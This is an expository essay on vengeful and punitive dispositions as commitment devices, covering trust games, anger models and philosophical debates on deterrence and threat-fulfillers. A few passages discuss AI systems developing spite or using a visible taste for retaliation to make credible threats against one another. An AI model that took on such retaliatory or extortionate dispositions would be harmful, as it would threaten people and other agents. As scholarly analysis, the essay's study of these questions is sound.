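# Vengeful and punitive dispositions as credible commitment devices

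## Threats, credibility and the wish to retaliate

A vengeful disposition is a stable tendency to harm another agent in response to something it did, out of a desire for the harm itself. A vengeful agent retaliates even when doing so leaves it worse off in the long run. A line of argument in economics and game theory holds that this disposition can be an advantage, because an agent known to want revenge can make threats that others believe, and it seldom has to carry them out. Economists call such a disposition a commitment device, meaning anything that binds an agent now to an act it would otherwise not choose when the time comes.

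The idea grew out of Cold War work on bargaining and deterrence. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) raised it in passing in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In the late 1980s, the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank developed it into a theory of emotions. On this theory, natural selection gave people rage, love and jealousy partly because these feelings hold them to courses of action they would otherwise abandon. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, say Schelling hit on this theory more or less by accident.

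### A game of trust with a punishment stage

A commitment device can be useful when a believable threat would make both sides better off, as in the simple trust game in *Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009). Two players, Self and Other, meet once. Self can opt out, in which case both get 0, or trust Other. If Other then cooperates, each gets 1. If Other defects, Other gets 2 and Self loses 1. Self is like a buyer deciding whether to pay in advance, and Other is like a seller who can then ship the goods or keep the money without shipping.

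After a defection, Self can inflict harm of any size h on Other, but loses c times h itself. Friedman and Singh (2006) set c at 0.5 in the numerical example in the working-paper version of *Equilibrium Vengeance*, so Self loses half a unit for each unit it takes from Other.

| What happens | Self gets | Other gets |
|---|---|---|
| Self opts out | 0 | 0 |
| Self trusts, Other cooperates | 1 | 1 |
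| Self trusts, Other defects, Self lets it go | −1 | 2 |
| Self trusts, Other defects, Self inflicts harm h | −1 − 0.5h | 2 − h |

Cooperation gives the pair a combined payoff of 2. Even an unpunished defection gives them 1, more than the 0 they get if Self stays out, but Self bears the loss and has no reason to accept it.

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction. They start with the last move, work out what the player who makes it would do, take that as given, and work back one move at a time to the first. The method assumes that both players know the payoffs and that each expects the other to choose whatever it likes best when its turn comes. Suppose for now that Self cares only about its own payoff in the table.

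If Other defects, Self is left with −1 and makes the last move. Inflicting harm of size h would reduce Self's payoff to −1 − 0.5h, so Self does best to inflict none. Other knows this and would defect, since defecting brings 2 and cooperating brings 1. Self therefore opts out at the first move, because trusting would lead to −1 and opting out gives 0. Both players get 0, though each could have had 1.

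Lowering the cost of punishment does not make the threats credible. Even with c at 0.01, Self would be very slightly better off doing nothing after a defection, so the argument still applies. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) uses a game in which the first player can either split $20, keeping $7 and leaving $13, or grab $17 and leave $3. After a grab, the second player can accept or wipe out both amounts. Giving up $3 to destroy the grabber's $17 is a bargain for a player who wants the grabber to lose, but a player who wants only money still accepts.

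If Self and Other expect to keep meeting, Self might punish a defection today to get better treatment tomorrow, and Friedman and Singh grant that repetition can support cooperation between partners who meet often, predictably and without a foreseeable end. A known last meeting removes this incentive, at least for players who reason all the way back from it. In that meeting Self has no future to protect and lets a defection go. Both players know this, so punishing in the meeting before would gain nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. People also often do business with partners they will not see again, which is the case that interests Friedman and Singh.

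### What makes a threat credible

Self would like to threaten Other. Other prefers to cooperate if it expects to suffer more than 1 in harm for defecting, so suppose Self announces that it will respond to defection with harm of 1.5. If Other believes this, it expects 0.5 from defecting and 1 from cooperating, so it cooperates. Self then gets 1 without having to punish. But if Other defects anyway, carrying out the threat would lower Self's payoff from −1 to −1.75. Other can work this out too, so it has reason to doubt the threat.

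The threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium, the basic solution concept of game theory, in which neither player gains by changing only their own plan. This is the case when Self plans to trust and to punish a defection, and Other plans to cooperate. But the equilibrium depends on a punishment that Self would not carry out if Other defected. Game theorists following Reinhard Selten therefore also require each player's plan to be their best from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Dufwenberg and colleagues read this refinement as ruling out non-credible threats, the ones it would not be in a player's interest to carry out.

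Schelling defined a threat as an assertion that one will respond to another party's action by doing something one would plainly prefer not to do if it came to that. The problem of credibility is therefore part of the definition. He suggested the word "warning" for announcing what one would want to do anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, but if he says he will shoot, he is making a threat.

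A threat is credible when its target expects the threatener to carry it out if the target ignores it. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict and cooperation involving advanced AI instead treats credibility as a question of whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. A threat's effect depends on the target's expectation, however it arose, so a convincing bluff deters as well as a real commitment until somebody calls it.

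Merely stating the threat ought to achieve little. Dufwenberg and colleagues separate two things that ordinary speech runs together, the threat as a message and the threat as a harmful option that a player has available. Self has the option in the trust game. Sending Other a message about it changes nobody's payoffs, and on the standard analysis it therefore changes nobody's behaviour. (Their own theory departs from this for players prone to anger, because someone who has come to expect compliance is more frustrated by defiance.)

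According to Schelling, a threat can work if the threatener rearranges or displays its incentives so that carrying out the threat would be the better course once the occasion arose. He describes several ways to do this. The threatener can stake a reputation on following through, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent whose salary depends on executing the threat and who loses nothing by doing so. It can also remove the possibility of retreat, like a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop, so that the other driver has to yield. In the trust game, a contract would be enough. If Self owed a fine of 1 whenever it failed to answer a defection with harm of 1.5, its payoff after a defection would be −2 if it let the defection go and −1.75 if it punished. Self would therefore punish, and Other would foresee this and not defect, so Self would neither owe the fine nor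 have to punish.

Schelling briefly includes revenge among these devices, suggesting that a threatener might pretend to want it so badly that the damage to himself would not stop him. He thought this option was "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful". An agent that really wants revenge needs no contract, because it already has an incentive to follow through.

Schelling also argued that a threat cannot be too large for deterrence unless its size makes people doubt it, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. Nor does it have to hurt the target more than the threatener. The owner of a new car, for example, can threaten to ram an old one. Both points hold up well enough when everyone acts as intended. But when people sometimes defect by accident, the threatener has to carry out some of its threats, and carrying out a large one harms the threatener more than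 carrying out a small one.

### Reasons to punish

An onlooker who sees Self punish Other learns little about Self's motive. Self may be punishing instrumentally, meaning only for the expected effect on later behaviour, whether Other's or that of people watching. An instrumental punisher does nothing in a single meeting with no audience, and its threats fail for the reasons given above. A vengeful Self punishes even there, because it wants Other to suffer for the defection. Vengefulness is a form of spite (valuing another agent's loss for its own sake) that is triggered by a wrong. Friedman and Singh's vengeful players are ordinarily selfish, except that they punish those who betray their trust.

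An agent can also punish because that is its policy. A billing program that adds a surcharge to every late payment punishes lateness without wanting anything. The broader term "punitive disposition" covers any stable tendency to punish breaches of a rule or agreement, whether it comes from a taste for punishing or only from a fixed policy. The difference may not matter much for making threats believable, since Other only needs to know what Self will do. It matters more once something goes wrong, because a policy prescribes only a certain response, while someone who enjoys the harm may look for occasions to inflict more.

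Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton draw a similar line for AI systems in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. They define spite, which includes vengefulness, as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, and distinguish it from punishing norm violations for instrumental reasons. They want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, but admit that good tests for telling such punishment from spite still have to be developed.

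An avenger can do what it wants and still end up materially worse off, because material payoff and subjective utility are separate measures. Material payoff, which biologists call fitness, is what an agent actually gains or loses, and it determines how far agents of that type spread. Subjective utility is what the agent tries to maximise. The two are equal for the selfish Self of the backward induction. They differ for a vengeful Self after a defection, because in Friedman and Singh's model Other's loss then adds to Self's utility but not to its fitness. Such a Self may well prefer inflicting harm of 1.5 to letting the matter go, because the satisfaction outweighs the 0.75 it loses by retaliating, even though its material payoff falls from −1 to −1.75.

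Without this separation, the claim that revenge can benefit the avenger would be empty, since one could always reply that the avenger got what it wanted. With it, the claim is hard to defend, because once Other has defected, an unvengeful Self always does better materially than a vengeful one. Friedman and Singh remark that by this reasoning the meek should have inherited the earth long ago. If a taste for revenge brings any material benefit in a single meeting, it must do so before Other defects, by changing what Other does.

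### Deterrence and extortion

Self would like to make a deterrent threat, of the form "do not harm me, or I will harm you." An extortionate threat has the form "give me this, or I will harm you." *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she tells him she will press it unless he pays her $1,000. The essay separates extortion from retaliation by comparing each with a default, roughly what the agents would do if each pursued its own interests. Alice has no reason of her own to press the button, so she is threatening to put Bob below the default unless he pays. Retaliation also leaves both sides worse off, but it comes only in response to an uncooperative or harmful act.

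Alice and Self have the same credibility problem. If Bob refuses, pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing. Any device that made her certain to press would make the extortion more likely to succeed, and a contract or a hired agent would work as well for her as for Self. A desire to avenge wrongs is a little more selective. It helps Alice only if she regards Bob's refusal as a wrong, but some extortionists do see refusal that way.

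Bob might also have a button, one that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, pressing costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500. Bob's deterrent threat makes Alice's extortionate threat much less attractive, but if she presses anyway, his response destroys another $3,000.

In the trust game, Self can harm Other only after Other defects, so Self cannot extort a larger share from an Other that has cooperated. Any conclusions about revenge drawn from the game therefore concern only deterrence, and applying them to agents like Alice requires further argument.

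The boundary is not always clear, because people can disagree about the default. Some laws punish bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. The essay concedes that such a law is technically extortion if a pure egoist would by default walk past, though the average person gains from it and most people see it as legitimate. Schelling drew a related distinction that is easier to apply. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he separated deterrence, which keeps an adversary from starting something, from what he named "compellence", which makes an adversary do something. After making a deterrent threat, the threatener can wait. A compellent threat often requires the threatener to begin the punishment and continue until the other side gives in, so the threatener must be able to endure carrying it out for that long. Extortion usually compels, but so does a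 threat meant to recover stolen property, which few people would call extortion.

The target of a threat has to judge what the threatener really wants, and Schelling doubted that people can show this even when they are desperate to. A prisoner under torture, for example, cannot prove that he doesn't know the secret. Schelling made an exception for artificial games in which cards record each player's values, because a player can turn the cards face up. AI systems that could inspect each other's code, preferences or policy would be in the same position, or close to it. They might then gain more than people do from a real taste for retaliation, or a visible policy of retaliating might deter just as well without it.

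## How a taste for retaliation makes a threat believable

The surest way to convince someone of a claim is often to make it true. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants the seller to believe that he will pay at most $16,000. Saying so proves nothing, but the buyer could first make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. His claim would now be true, and he would only have to show the seller the bet.

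The same reasoning makes some kinds of irrationality useful. Schelling observed that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he added that someone who has drugged himself cannot give in to an extortionist, and that a reputation for losing self-control weakens the threats other people make. He saw no conflict with rational choice theory, because a person can rationally wish to be able to switch off some of his rational capacities in a particular situation.

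Schelling mostly had in mind tactics that a negotiator might use deliberately. Hirshleifer (1984), in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, a working paper he published in 1987, argued that emotions can serve the same purpose as the bets and contracts in Schelling's examples. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, built a model in which tastes emerge because they help people bind themselves to actions that will later look unattractive. Blushing, his example, may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but a reputation for blushing is useful in situations that call for trust. Anger makes threats believable in a similar way. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, summarises the 1988 book in which Frank argued that guilt restrains people from cheating when they would gain by it, and that anger drives them to punish a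 cheat when they would be better off letting the matter go.

### The threshold in the trust game

Friedman and Singh put this idea into the trust game by giving Self a reason to punish. If Other defects, Self gains v × ln h in subjective utility from inflicting harm of size h. Here ln is the natural logarithm and v measures how vengeful Self is. After a defection, Self therefore chooses h to make the following as large as possible:

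−1 − c × h + v × ln h

The −1 is the loss from the defection, and c is what Self gives up for each unit of harm it inflicts. Because of the logarithm, each further unit of harm pleases Self less than the one before. At harm h, the marginal satisfaction is v/h and the marginal loss is c, so Self keeps adding harm until the two are equal, at h = v/c. Self's total loss from retaliating is c × v/c = v, so v is also the amount Self will give up for revenge.

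Other can do this calculation too. Defecting would bring it 2 − v/c, and cooperating brings 1. It cooperates when the harm is greater than the extra 1 it could gain by defecting, that is, when v is greater than c. Self expects this and trusts. Both get 1, and Self never has to punish. With c at 0.5, as before, the numbers look like this:

| Vengefulness v | Harm Self would inflict | Cost to Self | Other's payoff if it defects | What happens |
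|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Self opts out; both get 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | Self opts out; both get 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Self trusts, Other cooperates; both get 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 | Self trusts, Other cooperates; both get 1 |

A Self with v at 0.75 would inflict harm of 1.5, the same threat that a selfish Self could announce but not make credible. Backward induction still gives the answer, but Self now has different preferences after a defection. A low c, meaning that punishing takes little from Self, did not help a selfish Self but now helps a great deal. With c at 0.01, a v of 0.02 is enough. Raising v above the threshold brings no further gain, since the last two rows of the table have the same outcome.

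Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the formula implies that even a faintly vengeful Self would always punish a defection at least a little. Friedman and Singh call the functional form convenient and say their results need only that harm and spending rise with v and have enough range. Replacing ln h with ln(1 + h) removes this implication. Self then ignores defections when v is below c and deters them only when v exceeds 2c, so the threshold for deterrence moves but does not disappear.

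### What has to hold

Other has to know about Self's taste for revenge before it acts. If it mistakes a Self with v at 0.75 for a selfish player, it defects. Self loses 1 and then gives up another 0.75 to take revenge, so it ends up worse off than a selfish player who had misplaced its trust. A vengeful Self that expects this stays out and gains nothing from its taste. Trusting Other does not prove the taste either, because a mimic, which only appears vengeful, would do the same. Friedman and Singh therefore assume that Other perceives Self's type directly, if noisily, and the amount of noise matters a good deal to whether the taste can survive. Reed and DeScioli make a similar point about people, that anger has to show if it is to influence anyone.

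The taste for retaliation also has to last until the moment of action. Suppose Self's anger cools from a v of 0.75 to 0.4 before it can strike. It would then inflict harm of only 0.8, and a defector who expected the delay would defect and keep 1.2. Emotions last partly because people do not control them very well. Someone who could dismiss anger as soon as retaliating went against their interests would be no more frightening than someone who never felt it. Reed and DeScioli note that people often don't know what their emotions are for and find them working against their conscious aims, like the traveller who wants to board a plane but is too afraid of heights.

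The target must also respond to incentives. Schelling pointed out that a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary who doesn't understand it, or a leader too weak to control the people he represents. A target can deliberately make itself unresponsive by acting before the threat arrives, committing itself first, or arranging to be out of reach of messages. If Other will defect regardless, a vengeful Self that trusts it gets −1.75, whereas a selfish Self would get −1. The argument also assumes that Other does not retaliate when punished. A vengeful Other may treat the punishment as a fresh wrong, but the derivation gives it no move to respond.

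Mistakes reveal a hidden disadvantage of vengefulness. Suppose Other means to cooperate but defects by accident 5% of the time. A Self with v = 0.75 then averages about 0.86 per meeting, and one with v = 5 averages 0.65, although both deter deliberate defection equally well. A mimic would average 0.90.

Finally, Self must be able to do enough harm without losing too much itself. If the most that Self can do is harm of 0.8, Other keeps 1.2 after a defection and will defect however much Self wants to retaliate. If Self can do enough harm but loses 3 for each unit, the threshold for v rises to 3. This matters only if Other sometimes defects by accident, because otherwise Self never has to retaliate. A Self just above that threshold loses about 4 in every accidental defection, so trusting stops being worthwhile once Other slips one time in five. If Self loses only 0.5 per unit of harm, a Self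 just above the new threshold can tolerate slips two times in five.

### Anger at disappointed expectations

In Friedman and Singh's model, v is a fixed trait and any defection triggers it. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, start from the psychological idea that frustration causes aggression, and make anger depend on what the victim had expected. In their model, a player's frustration is the payoff it expected at the outset minus the best payoff it can still get, or zero if that difference is negative. A frustrated player maximises its own money minus a penalty for the other player's money. The penalty grows with how much frustration the player blames on the other and with the player's sensitivity to anger, θ (theta).

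In the $20 game, the first player either shares, leaving the second $13, or grabs $17 and leaves $3. If the second player expected a share, a grab frustrates it by $10. Accepting is then worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to it, and punishing, which wipes out both amounts, is worth 0, so it punishes if θ is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018. If it expected a grab, it is not frustrated, and it accepts the $3 however hot-tempered it is. The game therefore has two equilibria when θ is large enough, one in which both players expect punishment and the first shares, and another in which both expect acceptance and the first grabs.

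Under the theory, the more resigned a victim is to a bad deal, the less they want revenge when it comes, so a bully has less to fear from a victim who is used to bullying. Friedman and Singh's avenger does not have this weakness.

Stating a threat can move the players from one equilibrium to the other. Dufwenberg and colleagues add an opening stage in which the second player either threatens or stays silent. Suppose both players expect sharing after a threat and a grab after silence. After a threat, the second player expects $13, so a grab would frustrate it and make it want to punish. The first player knows this and shares. After silence, the second player expects only $3 and would accept it. The second player therefore does better to threaten, and the threat is honest. The message works by changing what the threatener expects, and so what it will want to do if defied.

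The argument depends on expectations adjusting as soon as the message arrives. If the second player still measured its frustration against what it had hoped for before any message, staying silent would not make it less likely to retaliate. Both players must also already take threats seriously for a threat to make itself credible. The same equations permit an equilibrium in which everyone ignores threats, the first player grabs even after hearing one, and the second player accepts because it expected the grab.

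Trust may produce the necessary expectation without any message. In the trust game, a selfish Self trusts only if it thinks the chance of cooperation is at least one half, because otherwise it would do better to opt out. Its expected payoff is then at least 0, while its payoff after a defection is at most −1. A defection therefore frustrates it by at least 1, as Battigalli and colleagues define frustration.

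Whether anger deters depends on how the angry player assigns blame. Battigalli and colleagues compare three versions. In the first, a frustrated player becomes hostile to everyone around, like a handyman who hits his own thumb and takes it out on his apprentice. This is aggression but not retaliation, since the apprentice did nothing. In the second, the player blames whoever's action caused the frustration. In the third, the player blames others only as far as they meant to cause it. Deterrence works in the first two versions if θ is large enough, but fails in the third, at least in equilibria where nobody randomises. When both players expect a fair offer, the standard solution concept requires the victim to go on believing that the other side intended one, so the victim treats a greedy offer as a slip and forgives it. Battigalli and colleagues call that requirement questionable, but the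 result still shows a tradeoff. An avenger who forgives accidents avoids punishing people pointlessly, and also gives deliberate defectors an excuse.

They also prove that in two-player games of this type, where one player moves and the other responds, a responder prone to anger never earns less money in equilibrium than a selfish one. The proof assumes that the first mover knows how angry the responder can get. The result does not extend to bystanders. In one of their examples, Ann prefers an option that gives her 7, Bob 1 and Darryl 3, but the credible threat of Bob's anger makes her choose one that gives them 6, 2 and 2. Bob gains 1, and Darryl, who threatened nobody, loses 1. In *Anger and Political Conflict Dynamics*, Schnakenberg and Wayne use a similar trigger, anger at worse-than-expected outcomes that others caused, to model conflict between groups.

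### Other ways to bind oneself

Schelling's other commitment devices are often better than a taste for retaliation where they are available, but each can fail in its own way. Staking a reputation, for example, requires an audience. Schelling noted that if either the opening position or the final outcome stays secret, the audience cannot tell whether the threatener backed down, so a target with no audience of its own may insist on secrecy. A union that bargains with many plants can stake its reputation on one negotiation in a way that a firm with a single plant cannot.

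A commitment contract can fail if the third party agrees to cancel it. Schelling's house seller could find the person holding the buyer's bet, offer a small sum to cancel it, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the holder collects nothing. The contract that would let a selfish Self punish in the trust game, by fining it for letting a defection go, has the same flaw. Once Other has defected, Self has to spend 0.75 on punishment, and the holder will receive nothing. Self can offer the holder 0.1 to cancel the contract, which leaves both better off. If Other expects this, it will defect. Schelling suggested that betting with many people might make such deals too expensive, and he imagined institutions that would specialise in holding commitments and whose business would depend on never renegotiating.

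Hired punishers need a reason to punish. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has future accidents to consider. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, argue that the greater the burden of enforcing someone's commitment, the more a third party must gain by doing so. They expect arrangements in which members enforce one another's commitments to be among the most stable. One example is a savings club, where everyone pays in on schedule and members take turns receiving the pot. A principal might also hire an agent harsher than itself, but it then has to accept the agent's harshness.

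Automatic devices need no such reason. Schelling mentions a person who visibly carries explosives that would destroy both him and any attacker, and time locks on bank vaults, which a robber cannot frighten a clerk into opening. Nobody can bribe or persuade a time lock, but because it is automatic, it also cannot recognise an accident or respond to dangers that its designer did not foresee.

A taste for retaliation covers the cases these devices leave out. It works on a stranger in a single private meeting, with no court, audience or paid enforcer, and it covers wrongs that nobody thought to write into a contract. An avenger with a given v also inflicts more harm where doing so takes less from its own payoff. There is no third party to buy off, but the target can try to buy off the avenger. Suppose Self values revenge at 1.15 and gives up 0.75 to take it, a net gain of 0.4. After defecting,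 Other could offer Self 0.5 not to retaliate. Self would accept, and Other would keep 1.5, more than it would have got by cooperating. The threat still deters only if Self can hold out for more than 1, or if it regards such offers as an insult and turns them down.

The weakness of a taste for retaliation is that other people cannot see it as easily as they can see a contract. Fessler and Quintelier distinguish subjective commitment, which comes from valuing an act in itself, from objective commitment, which comes from outside penalties or the removal of alternatives, and they argue that signals of objective commitment are more reliable. In their example, a suicide bomber who acts out of outrage may falter at the last moment. One who has recorded a video announcing the attack is more dependable, because backing out would make him and his family outcasts. They note that terrorist organisations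 try to supply several motives at once.

They also object to calling emotions commitment devices. They reserve the term for actions people take to make a commitment hold, such as an alcoholic posting his demotion letter on the liquor cabinet to keep the shame fresh. In their view, Frank's usage splits a person into a strategist and a separate self who has the feelings. The objection is fair against any suggestion that people become vengeful because they have worked out the advantages. It doesn't affect Friedman and Singh's derivation, where v is given and only Other has to take it into account.

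## Whether it is rational to acquire the disposition and to act on it

Suppose that Self could choose its own v before meeting Other, perhaps by taking a drug. A visible v of 0.75 raises Self's payoff from 0 to 1, so even a selfish Self has a good reason to take the drug. But if Other defects anyway, the drugged Self will give up another 0.75 for revenge, and it is much less clear that this is rational. People rarely choose their tempers, and natural selection can favour a taste for revenge without anyone choosing it, but imagining the choice helps separate the reasons for having the taste from the reasons for acting on it.

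Philosophers argued about this mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. Suppose a country loses 100 if its rival attacks, and another 60 if it then retaliates. The rival has good spies, so bluffing will not work. The chance of an attack is 50% if the country does not intend to retaliate and 5% if it does. Its expected loss is then 50 without the intention and 8 with it, so forming the intention seems clearly rational. It would reduce the expected loss as long as it brought the chance of an attack below about 31%. After an attack, though, the country loses 160 if it retaliates and 100 if it does not.

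### An intention that a good agent cannot form

Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes situations in which an agent can probably prevent a terrible and unjust offence only by intending to harm innocent people if it occurs. The intention would very likely prevent the offence, and the harm threatened is roughly no greater than the harm prevented. But if the offence occurred anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

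Kavka argued that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Most moral philosophers had assumed the opposite, because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to. But a deterrent intention also changes what other people do, and if it succeeds, the act never takes place. Someone who forms one accepts a small risk of doing a great wrong to make a great harm much less likely, and may have no wish to carry out the threat.

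Kavka next argued that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention to retaliate, because rationally intending to do something involves being disposed to do it for the reasons one sees for it. An agent that does not treat the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive is not good, and one that does, but is disposed to retaliate anyway, is irrational. A rational and good agent can vow to retaliate, but on Kavka's account it is then only trying to form the intention. A vengeful agent can form it because it wants to punish serious offences however much this harms others.

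Kavka concluded that a good agent may have to corrupt itself. It could go through a process that it expects to change its values, such as a re-education programme, much as a lazy but ambitious student enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Conversely, an agent that is already vengeful might do wrong by reforming. Kavka answered the objection that bluffing would be easier than self-corruption by saying that an agent can bluff while it tries to change, and keep bluffing if it fails.

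If deterrence fails, Kavka's corrupted agent retaliates, and is wrong to do so. Kavka's argument justifies only the earlier decision to become such an agent. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, thought this justification would have been worthless to the early advocates of nuclear deterrence, who believed they were doing what a fully rational agent would do in their place. He defended that belief, holding that a rational agent can form and keep the intention to retaliate while knowing that carrying it out would be irrational.

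### Judging the intention and the act

David Gauthier, in a 1984 article, defended the retaliation itself. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs his reasoning, which in outline goes like this:

1. It is rational to form an intention if forming it maximises expected utility.
2. Forming the intention to retaliate maximises expected utility. (In the example, it cuts the expected loss from 50 to 8.)
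3. It is not possible rationally to intend an irrational act.
4. Retaliating after deterrence has failed must therefore be rational, even though by then it only makes things worse.

Kavka accepts something close to step 3 but reasons in the other direction, from the irrationality of retaliating to the conclusion that a rational agent cannot simply decide to intend it. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, denied that the two judgements have to agree. He thought it can be rational to commit oneself to irrational behaviour. Gauthier had called this position inconsistent because it involves accepting a policy while rejecting the acts that the policy requires. Lewis replied that his judgements were consistent because they were about different things, an intention formed today and a retaliation carried out tomorrow. In the example, 8 is a smaller loss than 50 and 100 is a smaller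 loss than 160, and these two facts do not conflict.

Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, supported Lewis by arguing that deterrence requires the intention or disposition to retaliate, but not the act. Retaliation happens only if deterrence has failed, so it cannot help the policy succeed. It is an unwelcome side effect, and someone can accept that a good policy has bad side effects without thinking those effects are good.

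Mark Vorobej, whose objection MacIntosh develops, also argued that retaliation is irrational by Gauthier's own standard. He granted that an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that maximises utility, but he applied this test again after the attack, when the best disposition is one of not retaliating. MacIntosh considers the reply, on Gauthier's behalf, that the agent already allowed for failure when it chose its disposition, so taking failure into account again counts it twice, and that an agent known to reconsider would deter nobody. MacIntosh answers that the situation has changed, because the disposition had a good chance of preventing harm before the attack but can only cause harm afterwards. It would be useful to the agent if retaliation were rational, but this does not show that it is.

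Lewis saw a better defence of retaliation, based on what an intention is. To give oneself an intention to retaliate, one has to implant a desire that will motivate the act, and retaliating then satisfies that desire. Lewis granted that this makes retaliation rational, but only in a minimal sense. If the new desire does not fit with the agent's other desires, acting on it does not serve those desires as a whole.

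This objection has less force against people whose vengefulness fits with the rest of what they care about, and Lewis thought that it often does. He doubted that a man could be said to love his country if he had no disposition to harm its enemies, and he would not reproach an Afghan patriot for avenging his countrymen. But he condemned nuclear revenge, because most of its victims would be people who lived in fear of the government that had ordered the attack.

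Lewis also thought that the puzzle had almost nothing to do with actual nuclear policy. A commander who had just suffered an attack could not know that striking back was useless, since it might disarm the enemy or stop the war. Lewis thought that the intention to counterattack only when it might do some good was frightening enough to deter. Kroon disagreed, and thought that real governments had held to the policy of massive retaliation, though perhaps not consistently. But Lewis's point applies well beyond nuclear weapons. If instrumental punishment would be enough to deter, a taste for revenge adds risk and no protection.

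### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

In the nuclear example only one side makes threats. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked what would happen if everyone could change their dispositions and everyone could see the result. He called people transparent if they cannot deceive one another. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats, even when he knows it will be worse for him. He otherwise acts in his own interest, so he makes a threat only when he expects to gain by it.

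Among transparent people, someone who becomes a threat-fulfiller and announces it will be believed. He could use this only to defend himself, but Parfit thought he would be tempted to go further. He could refuse to cooperate on a joint project unless he got the largest share of the benefits, or threaten mutual destruction unless others became his slaves. The disposition works equally well for all these purposes, because others believe he will carry out the threat whatever his reason for making it.

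Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, one of them a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that could blow up the island. By regularly threatening to set it off, he forces the other to work for him. Killing him would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. The only limit on his power is that he must leave his slave a life worth living, since otherwise the slave would have no reason to give in.

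The slave can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, even when he knows that doing so will be worse for him. Suppose, for illustration, that freedom is worth 10 to each man, slavery is worth 1 to the slave and 15 to the threatener, and an explosion leaves both with 0.

| Target's visible disposition | Threatener's payoff if he threatens | Threatener's payoff if he does not | Result |
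|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in when that is better for him | 15 | 10 | He threatens; the target gets 1 |
| Always ignores threats | 0 | 10 | He does not threaten; the target gets 10 |

Transparency helps the ignorer as much as the fulfiller. The fulfiller profits only if the target can see that he would set off the bomb. Otherwise the target might think he is bluffing and refuse, and both would die. The ignorer is safe only if the fulfiller can see that the ignorer would refuse, because otherwise the fulfiller would make the threat and both would die.

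A threat-ignorer has this protection, but he also cannot be deterred. If Other ignores threats in the trust game, it defects however vengeful Self is, so Self opts out and both get 0. Parfit thought it would probably be best for each transparent person to become a trustworthy threat-ignorer, who keeps his promises even when breaking them would be better for him. This would also solve the trust game, because Other would promise to cooperate, Self would see that Other would keep the promise, and each would get 1 without either wanting revenge.

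Becoming a threat-ignorer still carries a risk, which Parfit used to test Gauthier's view in a case he later named Your Fatal Threat. The threat-fulfiller briefly forgets that his former slave has become a threat-ignorer and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave knows that the threat is real but refuses, as he is now disposed to do, and they both die. Parfit held that it had been rational for him to become a threat-ignorer, because that was very likely to end his slavery at little risk. But refusing to hand over the coconut was irrational, because it was disastrous for him and did nobody any good.

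### Gauthier's revisions

Gauthier at first accepted that it was rational to refuse to hand over the coconut, because the man had been reasonable in acquiring the disposition to ignore threats. He later added that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. This condition seems to deal with the coconut case, since a man who is about to die because he ignores threats can see that acquiring the disposition was a mistake.

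Parfit then supposed that the man would have died years ago if he had not been a threat-ignorer, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better on the whole, so by the revised principle he should refuse and die, even though he need only hand over a coconut to be free. Parfit saw no reason for him to stay loyal to a disposition just because it had once saved his life. Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while it is still in one's interest to have it. This gives the right answer about the coconut, but it undermines Gauthier's main project of showing that keeping one's promises is rational, because someone who could gain by secretly breaking a promise would be better off, just then, not being trustworthy.

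In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew much of what he had said about threats but tried to save what he had said about promises. He compared two stories about neighbouring farmers. In one, a farmer whose crops ripen a week before his neighbour's assures the neighbour that he will return any help with the harvest. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has had the help, returning it would only make him worse off. Even so, he would be better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone.

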